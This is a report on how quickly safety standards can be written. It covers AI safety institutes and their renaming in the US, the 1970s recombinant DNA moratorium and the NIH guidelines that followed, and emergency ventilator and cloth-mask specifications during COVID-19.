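Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for involving them in writing standards because they employ experts, can bring companies and researchers together, and already work with each other across borders. ISO and IEC, by contrast, wait for their members to propose work and then proceed slowly.

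The paper compares three possible groups on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise. A group of the 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who include the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea, would be quick and expert but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group open to all the countries in ISO and IEC's AI committee would be slower and less expert but more widely accepted as legitimate. The smaller group with China added would fall between the two on speed and legitimacy. The paper recommends the small group for frontier AI safety thresholds and the broad one for subjects that benefit from wide participation.

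Documents from NIST and the EU's AI Office, which people often count as a safety institute despite its name, give some support to the claim about speed. They took nine to 25 months to produce, well under ISO's old average. But none of them sets a common threshold for dangerous capabilities, which is the job the paper would give the quick group. The US institute's closest document is its draft guidance on measuring uplift, which came three years after the government announced the institute. Skipping national ballots does not produce the missing measurements, but institutes could have an advantage in producing them because they can run the experiments themselves.

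These frameworks do lose some legitimacy, but not only because of the deadline. None of the main comment periods reached the 60 days that the WTO's code of good practice expects of standards bodies. NIST allowed 45 days for the preliminary cybersecurity framework and about five weeks for the generative AI profile. Extending the comment period on the second draft of the EU code to 60 days would have added only 33 days, less than half the time by which the final version was late anyway. A government can give outsiders more time to comment and still keep most of the speed.

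It is harder to give them a share in the decision. Elected legislators ordered the EU code, and more people took part in it than would fit on any ISO committee, so it has a reasonable claim to legitimacy within the EU. Foreign governments could observe but had no vote on a document that their companies might have to follow. Meta's refusal to sign also shows that participants are not obliged to accept the result.

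#### The renamed US institute

The American institute also shows that a government can remake an author that depends on it alone. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Carvao (2025) saw this as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. About a year later NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency, also dropped "safety" from its name. According to The National (2026), NIST said it did this because it had expanded the group's goals to include innovation and adoption.

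According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The institute was renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This second change is weaker evidence of its priorities than the first, because the order applied to terminology across the government.

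Under its new names, the center still evaluates models for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and develops methods for doing so. Its other tasks are a bigger problem than the renaming if it is to write international standards. They include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The WTO principles require a process that favours no particular country, so another government could respect the center's measurements and still have good reason not to let it choose the limits.

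A June draft bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would create a center for AI security and innovation at NIST by law. This would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not give other countries a say.

The White House gave up even more openness for speed. On 3 August 2026 it announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it did not release the document, the measurements or the date on which companies would start using them. The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are sound or tell who has passed them, though there may be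 good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. By the four dates used in this report, the framework has not been published.

Governments can use a quickly written framework first, and a more legitimate body can formalize it later. Pistillo suggests that companies first agree among themselves on the smaller skills that lead up to a dangerous capability, and that standards bodies then turn the list into a formal standard. Cybersecurity followed a similar path. NIST set out five functions in 2014, and in February 2021 ISO and IEC published a Technical Specification for cybersecurity frameworks built around the same five. Companies could use NIST's version during the seven years it took to reach international agreement.

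## Suspending research while safety rules are written

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied. They had provisional safety rules after seven months and detailed guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, after 23 months. This pause took place, unlike the AI pause proposed in 2023, so it is evidence of what safety rules a field can write while research is suspended.

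### From a phone call to a moratorium

The experiments depended on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome and copy when they multiply. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher could therefore open a plasmid, insert a gene from a frog or a virus, close the ring and put it into a bacterium, which would copy the foreign gene along with its own. The usual bacterium was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

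Scientists raised concerns about combining DNA from different organisms before the technique was easy. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. Fredrickson, a former director of NIH, recounts these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He also describes a conference in January 1973 at which about 100 scientists reviewed the dangers of tumour viruses and found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people.

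EcoRI made such experiments much easier, so one laboratory's caution was no longer enough to prevent them. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference on nucleic acids that he and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and recommend actions or guidelines, and their letter is dated 17 July 1973. The academy chose Berg to lead the work, and he held a one-day meeting on 17 April 1974, nine months after the letter. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

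The group (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They asked only for careful thought before experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were judging potential risks with little experimental data.

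The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. The moratorium's narrow scope must have made compliance easier, because researchers could continue most other recombinant DNA work.

### Four days at Asilomar

Berg and his fellow organisers began planning the international conference in September 1974, and three working groups started preparing reports in November. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH had set up its committee on 7 October 1974, ten weeks after the letter, but the committee did not meet until the conference was over.

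The working groups arrived with very different texts. Richard Novick's group on plasmids had written a long and cautious classification of experiments. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its two-page report the evening before the conference. It recommended handling most experiments under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented because he wanted to wait for safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell). A third group sorted experiments on DNA from animals and other complex organisms into three main levels of hazard.

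Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the additional safeguard of using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. This would allow research to restart without putting every experiment in a high-security building.

On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about negligence claims and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and gave the participants until noon to agree on it. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording, but only four or five people voted against it. NIH's committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

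The participants had one morning to comment on the text, compared with the 60 days that the WTO's code normally requires.

### Sixteen months to write the details

In May 1975 NIH's committee asked a small group led by the biochemist David Hogness to draft full guidelines. The committee revised the draft on 18 and 19 July. It then received many critical letters, mostly from people who thought the rules were too lax, and appointed a new group, led by the biologist Elizabeth Kutter, to write another version. In December the committee compared the three texts and voted item by item.

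NIH held a public hearing in February 1976, where it also consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June, and they applied from that day to NIH's laboratories, grantees and contractors. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar rules they replaced.

| | Interim rules | NIH guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 26 July 1974 | 26 July 1974 |
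| First full draft | 27 February 1975 | 19 July 1975 |
| Publication | 6 June 1975 | 23 June 1976 |
| First effect | 28 February 1975 | 23 June 1976 |
| Request to first effect | 7 months | 23 months |

The interim rules took effect three months before they were published because NIH's committee adopted the text directly from the Asilomar conference. The first draft of the full guidelines came less than five months after the conference, and criticism, rewriting and consultation took another 11 months.

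The request date here is the first time anyone asked NIH for guidelines. The guidelines took two years and 11 months if counted from the 1973 letter to the academy, and five years, less five days, if counted from Pollack's phone call. The seven months are a fair measure of how long researchers paused, but they leave out much of the thinking that made the rules possible.

Britain wrote its own guidelines over much the same period. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, Singer (1977) judged them similar to the American ones but hard to compare precisely, because the two countries defined containment levels differently. The British rules did not prohibit any experiments outright.

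### Matching each experiment to its containment

The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory:

- **P1** meant standard microbiological practice.
- **P2** added some precautions, such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets.
- **P3** required lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flowed in and not out.
- **P4** required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens.

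Biological containment limited what an organism could do if it escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened strain and vector that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 required an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

NIH assigned a combination to each type of experiment. These were the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA into *E. coli*:

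| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Most cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might function in people or the tissue might contain viruses that infect people. If a researcher purified one fragment to 99% and showed that it had no harmful genes, either kind of containment could drop by one level. An experiment with purified bird DNA therefore needed P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1. NIH ruled out a few experiments, including those with genes for potent toxins and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

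EK2 allowed no more than one in 100 million bacteria to survive with the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. If an accident released 1,000 bacteria, the chance that any would survive would be about one in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so 10,000 could survive if somebody poured it down a drain. Laboratories therefore still needed to handle waste carefully, even when they used weakened bacteria.

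A laboratory could test whether a strain met this limit, but nobody could test whether experiments with bird DNA needed P3 containment. Singer calls the hazard estimates conjectural and speculative. NIH therefore chose to set the levels high, review them at least once a year and lower them when evidence justified it. This meant the rules did not have to wait for a proper measurement of the hazards, which might have taken years. The approach could work because researchers already knew how to contain microbes, even if they did not know how dangerous these were.

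### Waiting for a weakened bacterium

The strain needed for EK2 did not exist when the Asilomar participants voted to rely on it. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, volunteered at the conference to make one, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. *Safety by design*, a review of biological safeguards, describes the resulting strain, χ1776, as highly sensitive to bile and dependent on two kinds of nutrient that it could not make. It could not colonise a mammal's gut even with no other microbes to compete with.

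Before researchers could use the strain, developers had to submit data on each combination of strain and vector, NIH's committee had to evaluate the data, and the director had to certify the combination. By January 1977, 23 months after Asilomar, NIH had certified χ1776 with two plasmids and one further system based on a virus that infects bacteria. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so researchers could do shotgun experiments with primate DNA only at P4, and few laboratories had P4 facilities. Researchers without such facilities still could not do these experiments, although NIH had permitted them in June 1976.

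The delay soon led to a breach. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not certified. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March on the advice of the laboratory's head, William Rutter. NIH certified another plasmid on 18 April, and Ullrich repeated the work with it. UCSF announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. Rutter had discussed the problem with a senior NIH official, but the university was slow to tell its own safety committee. A Senate hearing later examined the incident.

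The certified plasmid was technically inferior to the one Ullrich had given up, and less safe. A laboratory that had waited for NIH certification would therefore have used the riskier plasmid.

### What made the rules possible so quickly

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974. Their scientists shared enzymes and plasmids, met at the same conferences and knew each other's plans, so a breach would have been hard to hide. This helps to explain why the voluntary pause held. The field's small size is a weaker explanation for why the later rules held, because the technique was spreading quickly by 1976 and NIH sent copies of its guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors.

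NIH's control of funding did more for compliance than for speed. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold its money. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's committee, gives this as one reason for the system's success. The clearest example is Martin Cline of UCLA, who tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation in 1980. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. But NIH's funding cannot fully explain the system's success. Researchers observed the 1974 pause before NIH had any rules to enforce, and so did scientists abroad whom it did not fund. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) also describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in producing guidelines on both continents.

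The evidence is stronger for existing safety practice, because some parts of the guidelines had precedents and others did not. Physical containment came almost entirely from methods for handling dangerous microbes, and the Center for Disease Control already had a list ranking pathogens by hazard, so the virus group could write its report in an evening. Biological containment had to be invented and tested, and it was still delaying experiments in 1977.

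Many of the scientists involved did not know the existing practice well. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little microbiology (quoted in Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). At Asilomar, members of the plasmid group admitted that they had too little experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The rules were quick to write partly because people from an older field attended the conference.

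The pause also gave everyone a reason to finish. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants on the first day that if they failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to. On the last morning Brenner proposed that work should resume with safeguards because "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. After the interim rules allowed most research to restart, the detailed guidelines took another 16 months. This is what one would expect if the pause created the urgency, though the guidelines were also longer and went through public consultation.

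Such pressure can also weaken the rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called at Asilomar for ending the moratorium without the restrictions the plasmid group wanted. The conference did not adopt his proposal, but a longer or broader pause might have won him more support.

The scientists also had less money at stake than their successors. Although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Commercial conflict slowed standards work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, but at Asilomar there were few products to cause such conflict. By Walters's figures, US industry spent $18.6 billion on health research in 1995 and the federal government spent $13.4 billion, so a funding agency would have had much less power over the field by then.

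### Weapons, ethics and private companies

The scientists made their task easier by limiting it to laboratory accidents. They did not try to settle whether anyone should alter human genes or who should profit from the technique. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that after Asilomar public debate moved from the ethics of human genetic engineering to regulation, public involvement and the accidental release of dangerous microbes.

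The Asilomar meeting also left out deliberate misuse. Containment rules for honest researchers could not stop a government that wanted a weapon. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have improved the discussion of that threat had he been there. One possible defence of the omission is that governments were dealing with weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but it had no inspection system.

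The public had little part in the early decisions. Berg chose the participants, and the 16 journalists agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part, but the participants did not formally discuss it at the conference.

NIH's hearing a year later did not satisfy everyone. In July 1976, soon after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. A panel of residents studied the evidence, and in February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. This second pause lasted about seven months, as long as the first.

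Companies were largely free to ignore the federal rules because the original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said they would apply the guidelines to their own grantees. Congress debated bills to cover everyone, but none became law. Genentech and Eli Lilly later voluntarily submitted plans to NIH's committee, which had to consider meeting in private to protect the companies' commercial secrets.

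### Loosening the rules took longer than writing them

Evidence soon suggested that the rules were too strict. In 1977 scientists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of *E. coli* K-12 becoming a dangerous gut pathogen. Curtiss, who had joined the moratorium and built the weakened strain, came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser requirements, according to the National Library of Medicine.

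NIH wrote the rules in 23 months but did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, about 30 months after issuing them. Walters blames the lack of a clear procedure for revision, which made proposals to change the guidelines look like attempts to break them. The promise of an annual review did not solve this problem. Pressure from Congress and from an activist health secretary may also have slowed NIH. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978, so the delay was not due to a lack of senior attention.

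The strict rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled" the work of determining the real risks, because scientists needed to run some of the restricted experiments to measure those risks. Strict initial limits are easier to defend if the people who set them also plan and pay for the experiments that could justify relaxing them.

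NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly in the early 1980s. Walters thinks Asilomar and NIH's committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most, and that the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975. The absence of later accidents does not settle whether the original rules were right, because scientists had to decide how to act before they could learn that the risk was low.

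### Self-government or self-protection

Walters sees the case as a model for introducing a new technology responsibly. In his account, scientists warned of a danger before anyone had been hurt, and NIH's committee met in public, published its records and later added members with a wider range of views. But even he would prefer to separate research funding from oversight in future.

Critics say a group of experts defined the problem so narrowly that only they were qualified to solve it. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites several historians who make this complaint and also examines the technology's commercialization. Stanford defended its patent partly as a way to control the technology's safety, but Yi finds little evidence of effective control in the cloning races that followed, and cites the breach at UCSF. That breach shows that a well-funded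 laboratory in a race was willing to risk a violation, or was at least careless about the rules, though one known breach does not show how common violations were.

Yi's history also contains evidence that the restraint was real. Mertz gave up the chance to be the first to clone a gene. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone frog DNA in bacteria, choosing a gene that seemed unlikely to raise safety concerns. Berg's laboratory lost its lead, and Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique. People protecting only their own interests would hardly have chosen that outcome. But the best evidence of self-protection comes from Fredrickson, who defends Asilomar yet still describes scientists uniting to resist outside control. The scientists seem to have accepted real limits on their research partly so that they could keep setting those limits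 themselves.

Greater public involvement would not necessarily have damaged the field. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that local regulation around Boston helped the modern biotechnology industry operate there rather than hindering research. But public involvement could have prolonged the pause. If scientists had waited for NIH's public hearing in February 1976, the moratorium would have lasted about 19 months instead of seven. The Cambridge residents took less time, but they started from NIH's finished guidelines.

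## Emergency specifications during the COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020, British officials published a specification for emergency ventilators six days after ministers decided to have the machines built. That month, French experts wrote one for cloth masks in a week. Both took much less time than the 26 weeks ISO's rules require even when everybody already agrees.

| Document | Request | First full draft | Publication | First effect | Request to publication |
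|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ventilator specification | 12 March 2020 | 14 March 2020 | 18 March 2020 | 15 April 2020 | 6 days |
| AFNOR SPEC S76-001 (French masks) | 20 March 2020 | by 27 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 29 March 2020 | 7 days |
| CWA 17553 (European masks) | by early June 2020 | by 17 June 2020 | 17 June 2020 | voluntary | 2 weeks or more |
| ISO/PAS 45005 (safe working) | after May 2020 | May 2020 (British text) | December 2020 | voluntary | under 8 months |
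| ASTM F3502 (US masks) | April 2020 at the earliest | before February 2021 | February 2021 | during 2021 | under 11 months |

Some of these dates are limits rather than exact dates. The time for ASTM F3502 is counted from April 2020 because US health officials began advising the public to wear cloth face coverings that month.

### The ventilator specification

A mechanical ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. In early March 2020 planners thought England might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators, but its hospitals had about 7,400 machines, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). On 12 March ministers put the Cabinet Office in charge of increasing domestic production, according to the public inquiry's report on pandemic procurement (Hallett, *Module 5 Report*,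 2026). The health department published a very basic specification on 14 March, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, issued a fuller version on 18 March.

The *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* (2020) set out the least that intensive-care doctors, anaesthetists and regulators would accept in an emergency. Among other things, a ventilator had to:

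- deliver a breath of 400 ml, give or take 10 ml, at rates from 10 to 30 breaths a minute;
- limit the pressure to 35 cm of water by default, with a mechanical safety valve that opened at 80 cm;
- run continuously for 14 days, and for 20 minutes on its battery if the mains failed;
- need no more than 30 minutes of training for a doctor with some experience of ventilators.

The drafters could write this in days because they had decades of standards to draw on. They cited ISO, IEC and British documents for gas connectors, alarms, software and materials. BSI, the British standards body, opened access to some of the relevant standards (BSI, 2020). ISO already had a standard for critical-care ventilators, ISO 80601-2-12, but the drafters accepted that no manufacturer could show full compliance with it in time, so they insisted only on the essential safety requirements.

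MD-TEC, an independent laboratory in Birmingham, tested the machines by connecting them to an artificial lung. The test protocol lists 180 combinations of settings, in five tables of 36, that vary lung stiffness, airway resistance, breathing rate and oxygen level. The protocol shows signs of haste. Each table repeats four earlier combinations, apparently by mistake, where the pattern calls for slow breathing with high oxygen. The noise limits were still marked "TBC" in the last version. These gaps probably did little harm, because one expert laboratory ran the tests and could vary them, but they would matter more in a standard that dozens of laboratories had to apply identically.

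The regulator, the MHRA, held no public enquiry or ballot. It also postponed the usual certification, which it said could take 18 to 24 months. Instead, it could authorise a device for "exceptional use", which let hospitals use it before it had its CE mark, the European sign of conformity.

Penlon, a small maker of anaesthesia equipment, was the first to benefit. *Witness Statement of Mary Patricia Ryan, Penlon Limited* (Ryan, 2024) describes how the company combined three of its CE-marked devices into one ventilator, the ESO2, and presented it on 20 March to officials, who selected it overnight. The MHRA authorised it on 15 April, after laboratory tests and an assessment on patients in Southampton, on condition that an outside certification body kept reviewing the technical file. That body awarded the CE mark on 25 June. Ryan was Penlon's regulatory director and naturally defends the machine,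 but the dates show that full certification took about three months when the regulator, the certifier and the manufacturer talked almost daily.

#### Eight versions in 23 days

The MHRA's log lists eight versions of the specification between 18 March and 10 April. The early versions were for a ventilator that would mainly stabilise a patient for a few hours. Doctors then learned that COVID-19 patients stayed on ventilators longer than other patients with pneumonia and produced far more fluid in their airways, which staff had to suck out as often as every hour. The last version therefore gave more weight to a suction test and included a request for more machines that could support a patient's own breathing.

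Between October and December 2020, Penlon upgraded the 11,683 ventilators it had already delivered, adding a breathing mode for the most vulnerable patients. Nobody knew enough about the disease in March to specify this correctly. A quick first version still made sense because a delayed one would have arrived after the April peak.

#### Why hospitals used so few of them

More than 5,000 companies and individuals answered the government's appeal. The Cabinet Office's technical panel supported 17 candidates, and the government ordered four designs. All four were existing machines or adaptations of them.

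In July 2020, the Cabinet Office's *Ventilator Challenge hailed a success as UK production finishes* (2020) named four wholly new designs, including one from the vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson, that had reached the performance the MHRA required. MD-TEC thought doctors could have used any of them. By then it was clear that the machines already on order would be enough, so the government cancelled the rest. But Hallett reports that assessors found Dyson's ventilator less clinically viable than others, and Ryan complains that the government funded several projects with no chance of reaching patients in time. These accounts are compatible, since a machine can meet a minimum specification and still be too late or too limited to be worth building.

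Even the successful designs mostly arrived too late for the emergency. Around the peak on 14 April, English hospitals had 2,938 unoccupied beds with ventilators, while the government's appeal had produced only about 200 machines. By mid-September the NHS had received about 2,150 of the more than 20,000 ventilators that the government had bought or commissioned. This low use mainly reflects a forecast of need that was far too high, so it is poor evidence against the specification.

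The government sped up the work by backing many designs at once. It estimated that £113 million of the programme's £277 million would go on designs, parts and factory space for ventilators it never bought. It also protected manufacturers against some legal claims. A standards committee has no comparable budget, so it usually has to choose between proposals before anyone has built them.

### Cloth masks

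AFNOR, France's national standards body, began writing a specification for cloth masks on its own initiative on 20 March 2020. More than 150 experts contributed without meeting in person, and AFNOR published the text on 27 March. Two days later, the French government used AFNOR's methods to define two categories of non-medical mask, according to *AFNOR releases general purpose mask standard* (2020), a summary by the testing company SGS.

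AFNOR's *Masques barrières* (2020), the version that followed on 28 April, contains both categories. The fabric must stop at least 90% of particles 3 micrometres across in a category 1 mask, and at least 70% in a category 2 mask. It must also let enough air through, for instance 96 litres per square metre per second under a set pressure. AFNOR took its breathability tests from standards for surgical masks, respirators and textiles, and one of its filtration tests from a protocol by the French defence procurement agency. It chose methods partly because French laboratories already had the equipment.

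AFNOR saved time in three other ways. It did not put the document through the formal approval that a French standard needs, and it warned readers in the foreword not to treat it as one. It required no outside certification, so manufacturers declared conformity themselves. It also let manufacturers replace the main filtration test with an expert's judgement based on the fabric's data sheet. A buyer therefore could not tell from the category on the packet whether a laboratory had tested the fabric.

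The specification also sets no requirement for how tightly a mask seals against the face, although AFNOR acknowledged that overall performance depends on it. If the fabric stops a share E of particles and a share L of the air escapes around the edges, the mask as a whole stops only

E × (1 − L)

of them. A category 1 mask with 30% leakage stops 63% of the particles, while a category 2 mask with no leakage stops 70%. The official ranking can therefore put the less effective mask first.

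#### From two weeks to two years

The European Commission wanted a common specification as countries lifted their lockdowns. According to Centexbel, a Belgian textile research centre that took part, AFNOR again led the work, drawing on existing national guidelines, and CEN published the specification on 17 June 2020. The drafting took two weeks. Like the French text, the specification has two filtration levels, 70% and 90%.

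CEN could move this fast because it published CWA 17553 as a workshop agreement, which needs no national ballot. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN published a new technical specification on community face coverings* (2022), CEN's textile committee started turning the agreement into a more formal Technical Specification at the end of 2020. CEN published the result nearly two years later, in November 2022, even though the committee had a complete text to start from. By then most European governments had dropped their general mask rules.

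The new version has a higher status than the old one and also differs in content. CEN's *Textiles and textile products* (2022) lists fit among its design requirements. The public still had guidance during the wait, because the workshop agreement stayed available until CEN withdrew it that month. In March 2021 BSI based a British specification on the agreement, again to save time.

#### Whether cloth protects the wearer

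A standard for how well a cloth mask filters particles is easier to write than one for how well it protects its wearer. Laboratories have measured how fabrics filter particles for decades, but protection also depends on fit, behaviour and how the virus travels.

The expert bodies disagreed about whether community face coverings protect the wearer. KAN's *CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA) on community face coverings published*, a notice from the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, states that such masks give the wearer "no protection whatsoever". AFNOR thought they could give limited protection. It required a measured efficiency of at least 30% for a manufacturer to claim that a mask also stopped particles smaller than 3 micrometres, compared with 94% for a medical-grade FFP2 respirator. In the United States, ASTM (2021) pointed to evolving research suggesting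 that face coverings could reduce the spread of disease and the amount of particles the wearer inhaled.

ASTM published its specification, F3502, in February 2021. Its committee on protective clothing adapted the filtration test that US regulators use for N95 respirators, which sends very fine salt particles through the material at 85 litres a minute. A mask reaches the lower filtration level if it stops 20% of the particles and the higher level if it stops 50%. Breathing resistance may not exceed 15 mm of water, or 5 mm for the higher breathability level. Accredited laboratories run the tests, and the manufacturer then declares conformity.

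The American 50% and French 70% filtration figures are not comparable because ASTM's test particles are much smaller and harder to catch. A buyer who compares two masks by the percentages on their packets could easily choose the less effective one.

Because leakage affects protection, ASTM required manufacturers to analyse their designs for it. But it made measuring leakage on people optional and set no limit, so even with nearly a year more, its specification did not fully measure protection. ASTM has since revised the specification several times. Measuring the effect of masks in daily life required field trials, which take longer. Researchers first reported the results of a large randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages in September 2021, about 18 months after AFNOR published its specification. They found fewer symptomatic infections where they had promoted surgical masks, but no clear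 effect for cloth ones. Because they compared whole villages, they could not separate protection of the wearer from protection of others.

### Safe working without a laboratory test

ISO/PAS 45005, published in December 2020, advises employers on running a workplace during the pandemic. It covers planning, risk assessment, hygiene, ventilation, suspected cases and staff wellbeing. ISO's committee on occupational health and safety based it on guidance that BSI had first published in May, and designed it to work alongside ISO 45001, the existing management-system standard for workplace safety. ISO issued it as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document it can publish more quickly when the need is urgent.

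The ISO document sets no performance limits for a laboratory to test, yet it took longer to appear than either the French or the European mask specification. A lack of scientific methods therefore cannot explain all the differences in speed. Countries had different laws and different advice on distancing and masks, and ISO had to write guidance that employers in all of them could follow. Counting from ISO's request also leaves out the earlier work on the British draft.

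In 2023 ISO published ISO 45006, a broader guide to managing infectious diseases at work. Employers could follow the 2020 guidance without any outside check, so its publication date does not show whether or when it changed practice.

### When the checks could not keep up

The worst problems with emergency documents in Britain concerned protective equipment such as masks and gowns. Regulators wrote joint guidance on the essential requirements for equipment without a CE mark. Hallett found that the guidance "was not initially fit for purpose". It assumed technical knowledge that new manufacturers lacked and did not make clear what evidence to submit, so the regulators revised it several times.

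Temporary exemptions sped up approvals. The average approval time for masks fell from about 12 weeks to two at the start of the pandemic, then rose to about five by November 2020. But regulators could not create laboratories as quickly as they could change rules. Britain had only one accredited laboratory for FFP3 respirators, and in July 2020 the wait to test a surgical gown was three months to a year.

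Much of the checking moved to the warehouse, and on 9 April 2020 about 4.5 million items were waiting for inspection at one distribution centre. By April 2022, inspectors had assessed nearly all the government's stock and ruled that 7.5% of it should not go to health and care workers. Rushed buying, forged certificates and poor guidance all contributed to this figure, so it does not measure how often the specifications failed. The ventilator programme avoided most of these problems by using one specification, one main laboratory and a short list of candidates.

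### How much urgency explains

Urgency sped up the work. Ryan describes Penlon staff working 18 to 20 hours a day, and ministers removed obstacles that would normally have taken months to clear. Nobody would have skipped the enquiries and ballots without the emergency. But equally urgent projects moved at very different speeds.

AFNOR's specification offers the clearest comparison because the same experts wrote all of it in the same week. They set limits for filtration and breathability, which had established tests, but left out the seal. The pattern was similar for ventilators. Penlon's combination of approved devices received authorisation 25 days after officials selected it, while the new designs were still some way from approval when the government stopped funding them. Derek Hill, a professor and unpaid adviser to some of the teams, told the Science Media Centre (2020) that scaling up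 existing designs had worked better than novel designs from talented teams with no experience of ventilators.

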